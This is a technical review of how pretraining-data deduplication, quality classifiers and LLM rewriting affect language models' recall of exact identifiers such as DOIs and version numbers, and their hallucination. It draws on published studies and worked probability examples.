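Deduplication deletes text that matches or closely resembles other text in the corpus, whereas fixed rules delete a line because of its form. Deduplication can therefore remove most occurrences of an identifier without removing it from the corpus. Some methods also treat pages that differ only in an identifier as copies, so the identifiers on the deleted pages may disappear entirely.

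### How deduplication finds copies

The simplest method computes a hash, a short code derived from a document's full text, and keeps one document per code. Changing a single character changes the code, so this method never treats two documents with different identifiers as duplicates. It only reduces how often each identifier appears.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) also looked for repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ. Their program joins the corpus into one long string and sorts its suffixes, the stretches of text that run from each position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", for example, sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours. It deletes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

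A DOI is much shorter than 50 tokens, but a long reference or a copied reference list can exceed that length. Deletion can also leave fragments. Suppose many journal pages carry the same 60-token notice ending in "https://doi.org/10.2196/", followed by a different number on each page. The program could delete the notice, including the start of the DOI, and leave a number that no longer looks like part of a DOI. This example is an inference from the algorithm, but stray text is a known problem. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a Chinese and English model, explains that its developers avoided this method for Chinese text because it left extra words behind and made documents hard to read.

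Line-level deduplication compares single lines across documents. It mainly targets menus, cookie notices and other boilerplate that extraction has missed.

MinHash finds documents that are similar without being identical. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia among the models whose developers used it. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues ran it in these steps:

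1. Split each document into overlapping five-word sequences, called shingles.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to the shingles and record the smallest value that each function gives.
3. Divide the 112 values into 14 buckets of eight.
4. Count two documents as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one bucket.
5. Group linked duplicates into clusters and keep one document from each, chosen at random.

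For each hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, s. This is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together. The probability of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b,

where r is the number of values in a bucket (8) and b is the number of buckets (14). It is about 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and over 99.9% at 0.9.

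MinHash is popular because it catches pages made from templates. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 and Wikipedia were computer-generated and differed only in details such as places, products and dates. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* likewise recommends MinHash for finding licences in which only specific names change. Such differences hardly matter for learning English, but an exact identifier may be the only thing that distinguishes one page from another.

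### Two release pages and one version number

Suppose a software project publishes a 400-word page for each release, and two of these pages differ only in one version number in the middle of the text. Each page has 396 shingles, five of which contain the version number. The pages share 391 shingles and have 401 distinct ones between them, so

s = 391/401 ≈ 0.975.

With FineWeb's settings, the program is almost certain to match the two pages and delete one. Even if the pages differed in 14 widely spaced words, they would still have a 56% chance of matching. Longer shingles lower the similarity of pages that differ slightly, but not enough to prevent the deletion here. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a corpus whose developers used 13-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.8. The similarity of these two pages would still be about 0.94, well above that threshold.

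Clustering can extend the loss to a whole series of releases. If the first page matches the second and the second matches the third, all three join one cluster, even if the first and third are too different to match directly. Which version number survives depends on which page the developer keeps. FineWeb chose at random, so it could keep an old release. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the most recently crawled page in each matching pair, which would usually favour the latest version.

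Package names are probably safer than version numbers, because a page about a package tends to repeat the package's name. Two 50-word registry pages that differ in one word have about a 93% chance of matching, but the chance falls to about 6% if they differ in a package name that appears in three separate places.

All these figures are inferences from the algorithm, based on the assumption that every shingle within a page is different. No known study has checked which version numbers or package names deduplication removed from a real corpus.

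### Llama 3's rule for repeated lines

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes dividing web documents into groups of 30 million and removing any line that appeared more than six times in a group. This rule could remove common installation commands. According to the paper, it deleted frequent high-quality text as well as menus and cookie warnings, but led to strong improvements in Meta's tests.

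Consider an installation command that always appears on a line of its own, in a corpus of 3 billion documents. That makes 100 groups. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) describes Meta's method as assigning lines to groups at random, in which case the number of copies per group approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the rule deletes every copy of a line that exceeds the limit, the expected results are:

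| Copies in the whole corpus | Average copies per group | Copies expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 300 | 3 | 275 |
| 600 | 6 | 267 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 67 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0 |

Deduplication removes the command for a popular package but leaves almost every copy of the command for a little-known one. The model then sees the less commonly written command more often, reversing the usual pattern.

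The damage to popular packages may still be small. The rule compares whole lines, so it does not affect a command inside a sentence, and it treats a command that specifies a version as a different line. Popular package names also appear in much other text. The rule matters more for identifiers that people nearly always write in the same form on their own line.

BibTeX records are a likely example, because they usually put each field on its own line. Thousands of records contain the same line for the year 2020 or volume 12, but few share a title. The rule could therefore delete a record's year and volume but keep its title, so the model would train on an incomplete reference.

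The installation command and the BibTeX record are examples inferred from the published rule. Meta has not released the training data, so outside researchers cannot count what the rule deleted.

*LP Data Pipeline* proposes grouping documents by website instead, which takes less computing time. This would stop a command on one site from counting as a copy of the same command on another. But a documentation site that repeats its installation command on every page could lose most of those copies.

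### What deduplication improves

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on data with such repetition generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to passages memorised from the training data. Deduplication cut that rate about tenfold. It also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, so training took less compute.

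Reducing verbatim copying protects privacy and copyright, but an exact identifier is useful only if the model can reproduce it verbatim. The tenfold drop in copying does not show that recall of identifiers fell as much, because Lee and colleagues measured copied passages in unprompted text, and much of what they removed was boilerplate. They reported no disadvantages from deduplication. Their main evidence was that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed the same or improved by up to 10%. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it would barely change if a model got worse at predicting the few that make up DOIs.

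Deduplication can also improve benchmark scores. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) removed repeated passages of more than 50 tokens from FineWeb, keeping the first copy of each. They split the data into parts and processed each one separately, so copies of a passage could remain in different parts. They then trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on 350 billion tokens each. The average benchmark score was 57.39% with this extra deduplication and 55.99% without it.

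The full GneissWeb recipe, which adds several quality filters, also raised world-knowledge scores from 39.0 to 41.1. This is some evidence against a general loss of factual recall, but the effect of deduplication cannot be separated from that of the filters. The benchmarks did not test identifiers.

### How far to deduplicate

More deduplication does not always produce better data. Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash to all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, starting with the newest and deleting any older page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on the remaining text scored only slightly better than one trained without deduplication.

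To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication. The other used the text that global deduplication had removed, which came to 171 billion tokens after they deduplicated it within the snapshot. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, apparently because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, while much spam appears only once.

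Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from deleting huge clusters of copies, and that deleting clusters of fewer than about 100 documents can do harm.

The choice greatly changes how often a page appears in the training data. If a publisher's page giving a paper's DOI is unchanged in all 96 snapshots, and a developer trains on 4 trillion tokens drawn at random from the 20 trillion, the page appears about 19 times. After global deduplication, it appears once, and so does the DOI if no other page gives it. A page found in only one snapshot instead rises from an average of 0.2 appearances to one.

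The researchers also tried lighter forms of global deduplication on the 20 trillion tokens:

| What they kept | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% |
| One copy of each repeated line | 77.8% |
| One copy of each repeated three-line passage, with every number read as 0 | 80.9% |
| One copy of each repeated line of ten or more words, and only documents with at least three sentences | 85% |

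All four methods gave worse benchmark results than deduplicating each snapshot separately, so Penedo and colleagues used none of them. The version that treats every number as 0 would have been especially risky for identifiers, because it cannot distinguish version 2.4.1 from version 3.5.2, or pages 45–67 from pages 12–19, if the surrounding words are the same. Keeping only one page per address would also lose version numbers, because a project's download page often stays at the same address while the version number on it changes.

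Global deduplication can also work well. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes near-duplicates across two Common Crawl snapshots. Models with about a billion parameters scored higher when trained on its data than on FineWeb, even without the pipeline's final quality classifier. But the pipeline's other filters also differ from FineWeb's, and two snapshots contain far fewer repeated pages than FineWeb's 96.

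Short training runs can hide the effects of repetition. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. A random sample of a billion tokens contained almost no duplicates, but in a sample of a trillion tokens, most documents appeared more than once, many of them up to eight times. A test of whether deduplication harms recall of DOIs would therefore need a long training run, or a smaller corpus with the same pattern of repetition.

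### Keeping count of the copies

Some developers now delete copies but record how many there were. TxT360, a corpus from the project behind the K2 model, includes the number of duplicates for each document. In their report on K2, which describes the corpus, Liu and colleagues note that repetition has several causes. A template may appear millions of times, but a good article may appear on several websites because people chose to repost it. The counts let developers restore the original frequencies or choose their own.

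*FineWeb2* describes one set of weights that TxT360's developers tested. Documents with two to five duplicates appear three times in the training data, and those with more than 1,000 appear ten times. Differences in how often documents repeat are therefore much smaller in training than on the web.

FineWeb2's developers thought these weights favoured the most duplicated pages too strongly. They grouped documents by number of copies and checked what share of each group their quality rules rejected. In most languages they examined, the rules rejected a larger share of the documents that appeared only once, and of those with the most copies, than of those in between. The developers repeated documents from the group with the lowest rejection rate ten times and did not repeat those from groups with above-average rates. This method, which they call "rehydration", generally raised benchmark scores.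 Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues still used it in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

Rehydration repeats documents but does not restore the variants that deduplication removed. If MinHash has reduced 20 release pages to one, repeating that page ten times teaches the model one version number more firmly but leaves out the other 19 pages. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, describe a method that could avoid this problem by keeping several near-duplicates from each cluster, so that developers can repeat a document in different versions. They also record how many snapshots and websites each document appeared in. They wanted more varied wording and did not test version numbers or other identifiers.

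It is not clear that more repetition helps in general. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, chose 138 billion tokens in different ways from DCLM-baseline, a filtered corpus that still contains many duplicates. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on each selection:

| Selection method | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
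| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of documents with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of documents that rank high on both a quality classifier and duplicate count | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The first method kept the most repetition and gave the worst scores. Random sampling from such a large corpus picked few duplicates, but it was more likely to include documents with many copies. The results suggest that a high duplicate count indicates a useful document, and that a model trained on a small share of the corpus gains more from new documents than from extra copies. When the researchers had less text to choose from, repeating the best documents up to several times worked better.

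MMLU, however, tests academic knowledge that a model can learn from many different documents. To recall a DOI, the model may need to see it repeated in exactly the same form. The best selection for MMLU could therefore be a poor one for DOIs. Fang and colleagues did not measure recall of identifiers.

### Repeating facts to reduce hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested directly whether repetition reduces false output. They started from a theoretical bound that ties hallucination to the monofact rate minus miscalibration. Under this bound, a model could invent less if fewer facts appeared only once, or if training made it overconfident about some of the facts it had seen.

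Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records with six parts: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They gave each fact a different frequency and sampled training records at those frequencies, which let them set the monofact rate. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

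The researchers then gave some training records extra weight, as if each had appeared one more time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Adding weight to every record had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same. The improvement came from unequal repetition, which deduplication removes.

For the second set of experiments, they fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with details such as birth date, college and employer. They repeated between 5% and 30% of the examples, chosen at random, up to ten times. The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

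| Models | Extra repetition at the start | Extra repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 40% from repeating 5% of the examples, comes from T5-Small with repetition at the end. T5 models use one part of the network to read the input and another to write the output. Most current chat models, like GPT-2, use a single network that predicts the next token, so GPT-2's smaller reduction of 8–10% is more relevant to them. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

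The 40% reduction also applies to biographies that the model generated freely. Miao and Kearns separately measured errors on prompts that gave a person's name and asked for one detail, which is closer to asking for a paper's DOI. After the late repetition, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts fell slightly and then stopped improving. Without the repetition, it kept falling slowly, while hallucination in free text stayed high. The repetition seems to have made the model produce well-learned facts more often, without teaching it many new ones.

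*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bigram experiment with a smaller set of invented facts. Extra weight reduced hallucination only modestly, and the rate did not fall steadily as the weight increased.

### Why the result may not apply to pretraining

Miao and Kearns present their findings as a challenge to the view that deduplication always helps. The findings are good evidence that repetition can affect hallucination, but pretraining differs from their experiments in several ways.

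Leaving duplicates in a corpus is very different from choosing which facts to repeat. The repeated biographies were a random selection of true facts, but the most repeated text on the web is largely boilerplate, and copies can spread false references as well as real ones.

Repetition also takes up training time. Showing 5% of a corpus ten times makes training 45% longer. If training time is fixed, every other document loses about 31% of its exposures. This matters little in a set of 10,000 biographies, but in pretraining it could leave many rare identifiers with too few exposures for the model to learn them.

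Copied documents also break the bound's assumption that training documents are independent samples. Suppose 1,000 independent documents contain 200 facts that appear only once. The monofact rate is 20%, so about 20% of new documents should contain a fact that is not in the sample. Copying every document leaves no fact that appears only once, and the monofact rate drops to zero. But the copies add no new facts, so about 20% of new documents will still contain a fact that is not in the corpus.

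A low monofact rate in a corpus full of copies can therefore be misleading. Deduplication raises the measured rate, which may bring it closer to the true share of missing facts. It does not fully restore independence, because whether a page survives depends on which other pages are in the corpus. Miao and Kearns avoided the problem by sampling their original training sets independently and treating the monofact rate as fixed when they added repetitions.

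For identifiers such as DOIs, counting both independent sources and total copies in the training data would be more informative than using either count alone. The number of independent sources that give a DOI indicates how widely people cite the paper, and the number of copies indicates how well a model is likely to learn the DOI. Deduplication can sharply reduce the number of copies without changing the number of sources.

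### Privacy training and invented facts

Ramesh and colleagues studied differential privacy, which limits what a model learns from any single training example by capping that example's influence and adding random noise to the model's updates. A number called epsilon measures the privacy guarantee, and lower values mean more privacy and usually more noise. Like deduplication, differential privacy reduces memorisation, so it offers a partial test of what models do when training prevents them from learning details.

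The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that people had written after the model's original training data ended. The researchers then gave the model the titles, had it write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the real article:

| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
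|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The private models wrote false claims in place of what they had failed to learn, and often repeated the same ones. People who checked a sample of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims from the private model. The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one on the same topics where their articles were less accurate, which weakens the case for judging deduplication by perplexity alone.

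Pretraining with differential privacy had a larger effect. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained this way, got 39.5% of its claims right on the science articles, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a similar model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before the articles existed.

In the experiment most relevant to exposure, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times per pass through the data, over 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass, or 15 times in total. With the least noise, a fact had to appear at least 7 or 30 times per pass; the paper gives both figures. At epsilon values of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60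 times per pass.

These results support the idea that models invent details when training stops them from learning the real ones. They do not show that deduplication has the same effect, because noise interferes with every exposure, while deduplication removes some and leaves the rest intact. The researchers also did not train the models to admit ignorance, and the facts they tested were not exact identifiers. Without noise, 15 exposures were enough, but a DOI may need more, because GPT-2 saw only a few short facts in that experiment, while a DOI appears among trillions of tokens of other text.

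## Quality classifiers and the choice of what counts as good text

A quality classifier scores each document against a standard of good text that the developers chose, whereas deduplication compares documents with one another. An identifier stays in the training data only if the page around it scores well. Classifiers often remove most of the text left after deduplication. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two of the best-known open corpora, each keep only about a tenth of the text that their classifiers scored.

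### How developers build a classifier

One method is to train a small model on examples of good and ordinary text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained the DCLM classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers, unlike the prose of an encyclopedia or a book. The classifier scores each document by how closely its words and pairs of neighbouring words resemble those in the good examples, and the DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps the top 10%.

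To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion a page met. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to Emami Gohari and colleagues.

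### What the benchmarks gained

Both classifiers improve benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, with 350 billion tokens each. The educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

In the DCLM experiments, Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing text with models of 1.4 billion weights. On an average of 22 tests, adjusted so that guessing scores 0, the classifier reached 30.2, against 27.5 without it. The choice of positive examples mattered even more. These results are for models with 7 billion weights, each trained on the top 10% of documents:

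| Positive examples | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, web pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the models had barely begun to learn what that test measures. A later model of the same size, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens that also included code and mathematics, scored 64%. Llama 3 8B scored 66% using 6.6 times as much compute.

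These classifiers improve some results and worsen others. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to the same corpus and trained models of about 1.4 billion weights. The average score over nine tests rose from 51.6% without filtering to 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 55.1% with DCLM's. But the FineWeb-Edu model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on HellaSwag, and both filtered models were worse at predicting ordinary web text, where perplexity rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 with DCLM.

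One DCLM result shows how benchmarks could lead developers to exclude text that contains many identifiers. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code. This helped models trained on less strictly filtered web text, but with DCLM-Baseline the average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who followed that score would leave out arXiv and GitHub, which are full of references and package names.

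### Which kinds of page score well

The scoring rules suggest that pages made up mostly of identifiers will score poorly. Under the FineWeb-Edu prompt, Llama scores a page on how useful it would be for teaching up to "grade school levels". A page earns a third point only if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. A changelog, which lists what changed in each version of a program, does neither. Penedo and colleagues chose this low level so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. DCLM's classifier should also give a low score to a registry page containing only a package name, a version number and a list of dependencies, because such a page shares few word pairs with a friendly explanation.

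*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) notes that the model underlying the FineWeb-Edu classifier can process only 512 tokens, or about a page of text. If the software cuts off longer documents at that point, as such software usually does, the reference list at the end of a paper doesn't affect the paper's score, and it stays in the corpus whenever the opening scores well. A web page that contains only references is scored on the references themselves, so they can cause it to be filtered out.

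Wettig and colleagues measured what the classifiers do to different kinds of page. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, used each classifier to select the best 30 billion tokens, and compared each format's share before and after. A value of 2 means that the format's share doubled:

| Format | Share of corpus | Change with FineWeb-Edu | Change with DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.6% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
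| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Structured data, such as tables | 2.1% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Content listings, such as search results | 7.9% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These figures count against the filtering hypothesis. Package names and references probably appear most in software documentation, programming forums and academic papers, and both classifiers increase the share of these sources. A training set of 30 billion selected tokens would contain nearly three times as much documentation as one of 30 billion random tokens.

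The selection still removes much of the documentation. It keeps 15% of the corpus, so documentation, whose share rises 2.7 times, keeps about 40% of its text. If the only page about a little-known package is in the other 60%, the model never trains on it. Under DCLM, only about 3% of the text in content listings remains.

The formats are also too broad to show how filtering affects registry pages, changelogs and lists of publications. A registry page might count as documentation, which DCLM's classifier favours, or as a product page, which it nearly eliminates. No known study has scored these pages separately or counted the identifiers on them.

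Penedo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring how well their two models predicted text from different sources. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity than the FineWeb model on arXiv papers (23.4 against 32.3), GitHub code (5.2 against 5.6) and Stack Exchange (8.9 against 9.1), but higher perplexity on Reddit and on Wikipedia articles about reference works. The large gain on arXiv suggests that the grade-school prompt did not exclude scientific writing. These averages do not show whether the model also got better at predicting the DOIs and page numbers in those papers.

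Developers can change the mix of pages without a classifier. Wettig and colleagues trained some models on the same mix of topics and formats that each classifier had produced, but chose pages at random within each group. This reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average gain and 35% of DCLM's. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of educational filtering while deciding separately how much documentation to keep.

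That decision still depends on which tests are used. The best mix of formats the researchers found for MMLU and HellaSwag together cut documentation to about a tenth of its original share, while the best mix for MMLU alone increased it 1.7 times. The researchers warn that these predictions are noisy, and documentation is such a small category that the difference may mean little. But neither test would lower a mix's score for leaving out package names altogether.

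### Style and the educational score

Quality classifiers can give different scores to two pages that contain the same facts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and not the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by slightly more. With a threshold of 3, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would accept 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) only after they were rewritten. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

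This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to presentation as well as content. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because a rewrite can make a page easier to learn from by removing clutter and putting sentences in order. The researchers also did not check that every rewrite left the facts unchanged.

They also asked students to rate 100 documents by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, with three ratings per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama model given the same instructions, which suggests that the classifier learned from inflated ratings. The gap may be smaller on typical pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

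A quality classifier will probably keep a package name more often when it appears in an article than when it appears in a bare list. The article might mention the package only once, while the list gives its exact name, current version and dependencies. A filter that prefers the article would keep the name in the training data but lose the version and dependencies.

### Removing bad text

Developers often describe a quality classifier as a way of finding more text like the positive examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study first released in October 2025, argue that it works mainly by removing bad text. Their starting point is what an ideal classifier calculates. Let g be how common a kind of document is among the good examples, and w how common it is in the web corpus. The score is then

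s = g/(g + w).

Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the corpus, while short lessons make up 2% and 0.2%. The classifier gives the articles a score of 0.67 and the lessons 0.91, even though the articles are five times as common among the good examples, because the score depends on how much more common a type of text is among the good examples than in the corpus.

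An accurate, well-written reference list could therefore score low. If reference lists make up 0.1% of a set of conversations and 1% of the corpus, they score 0.09. A classifier trained on papers with their bibliographies might give them a high score.

Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues supported the argument. They trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly selective data. With most sets of good examples, accuracy on the easier ARC questions kept improving as the filter became stricter. But the models got better at predicting the good examples only up to a point, and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the good examples than models trained on unfiltered text.

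In another test, the researchers used a classifier to select 20% of a web corpus. A model trained directly on this selection scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with the selection as its positive examples, and a model trained on the top 1% of text by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%.

The paper recommends using classifiers to remove bad data at scale instead of selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Looser filtering would keep more identifiers, but in the DCLM experiments, keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the average score from 41.0 to 38.7.

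### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues went further and asked whether filtering is necessary at all when a developer has plenty of computing power but a limited supply of text. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions:

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
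| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| All of these and the other RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| The full DCLM-Baseline process, with deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the same text. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on the first four filtered versions. This is consistent with junk text using up capacity that a larger model can spare.

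The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have disadvantaged it unfairly. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results. They also added documents with their words shuffled, and models with 330 million weights improved in most cases after enough training.

The training needed for unfiltered text to gain this advantage grows quickly with the amount of text. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version. With 2 billion tokens it needed about three passes, and with 10 billion about ten. Extending this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in the DCLM collection, the researchers predict a crossover near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) of training. They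 estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The prediction covers only the comparison with RefinedWeb, and the DCLM collection is 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

Filtering still helps at the computing power now available, as Mohri and colleagues themselves expect. Fang and colleagues found that training on DCLM-Baseline for ten passes gave better benchmark results than one pass over the ten-times-larger RefinedWeb text it was filtered from. The result held for models of up to 12.6 billion weights, once they adjusted a training setting that limits overfitting.

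Strict filtering with repetition could increase both the number of DOIs a model recalls and the number it never sees. Suppose that a DOI appears five times in the larger corpus. One pass over that corpus gives the model five exposures, which may be too few to learn the DOI. If two of the five mentions are in the top tenth, ten passes over the top tenth give the model 20 exposures. If none are, the model never sees the DOI.

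None of this work measured recall of identifiers. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured average loss, the quantity that training minimises, on the text collections C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, the last of which is synthetic. A model could achieve a lower average loss on unfiltered text and be no better at recalling package names. C4's rules also drop most lines that end in a DOI. The researchers ran three benchmarks of common sense and school science as well, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends.

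Their theoretical analysis is more directly useful. It treats a model's answer as a vote among similar passages in the training data. If p is the probability of the right answer before filtering, the improvement from a filter is

−log(p + (1 − p) × k_wrong/k_right),

where k_right and k_wrong are the shares of passages with right and wrong answers that the filter keeps. Filtering helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

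If 90% of the relevant passages give a DOI correctly, a filter that keeps 2% of the correct passages and 1% of the wrong ones raises the probability of the right answer to about 95%. Swapping the two shares lowers it to about 82%. This could happen if a classifier preferred readable articles with a miscopied DOI to bare lists with the correct one. However, the formula uses only proportions, so it predicts that removing 98% of all mentions evenly would make no difference. This conflicts with the evidence that recall depends on exposure count.

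Mohri and colleagues also checked how often Common Crawl contradicts the correct answers to MMLU questions. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the answer and 0.14 that refuted it. Errors may be more common in citations than in astronomy. The sample also came from before 2023, so it contained few of the false references that language models have since produced.

### Leaving facts out on purpose

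Microsoft deliberately removed some facts from the training data for Phi-3, a family of small models released in 2024. The technical report gives the example of a football result from the English Premier League, which might be good training data for a very large model, but Microsoft wanted a small model to use its capacity on reasoning instead.

The argument is plausible, because models with more weights can store more knowledge, and the smallest Phi-3 has only 3.8 billion weights. Educational filtering has a similar effect even when developers don't intend it. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier cut the share of pages about sport to a fifth.

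Phi-3 did well on general benchmarks but was weaker at factual recall. In the DCLM team's comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.9% on MMLU and averaged 57.9 across 53 tests, against 66.2% and 46.3 for Llama 3 8B. Microsoft acknowledged that the smallest model did poorly on TriviaQA, attributed this to a lack of capacity for facts, and suggested adding a search engine. But Microsoft did not publish a matching model trained with the facts that filtering removed, so nobody can separate the effect of filtering from that of size.

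Developers of newer models still use educational filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list SmolLM3, a small model from 2025, among models that use classifier-based filtering, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on FineWeb-Edu pages from 2021 to 2025. Small models still recall few obscure facts without search. Qwen3-4B, about the size of the smallest Phi-3, got only 13% of PopQA questions right this way. It had probably learned some of the facts it got wrong, so keeping more pages in the corpus might not have prevented those errors.

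## Rewriting training text with language models

Developers now also use language models to clean or rephrase the pages that quality classifiers select. Unlike selection, this rewriting changes the text, so it can delete an identifier from a page that stays in the corpus or replace it with a false one.

### Copying text and editing it

The most direct method is to have a model rewrite a passage and then train on the result. In the first part of *Data Darwinism*, Qin and colleagues split documents into chunks of 1,024 characters and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write a cleaned version of each. A DOI stays intact in the cleaned version only if the model copies every token of it correctly.

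In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to write editing commands that delete lines, replace a string within a line or insert new text. An ordinary program then carries out the commands, so any text the commands don't target stays exactly as it was.

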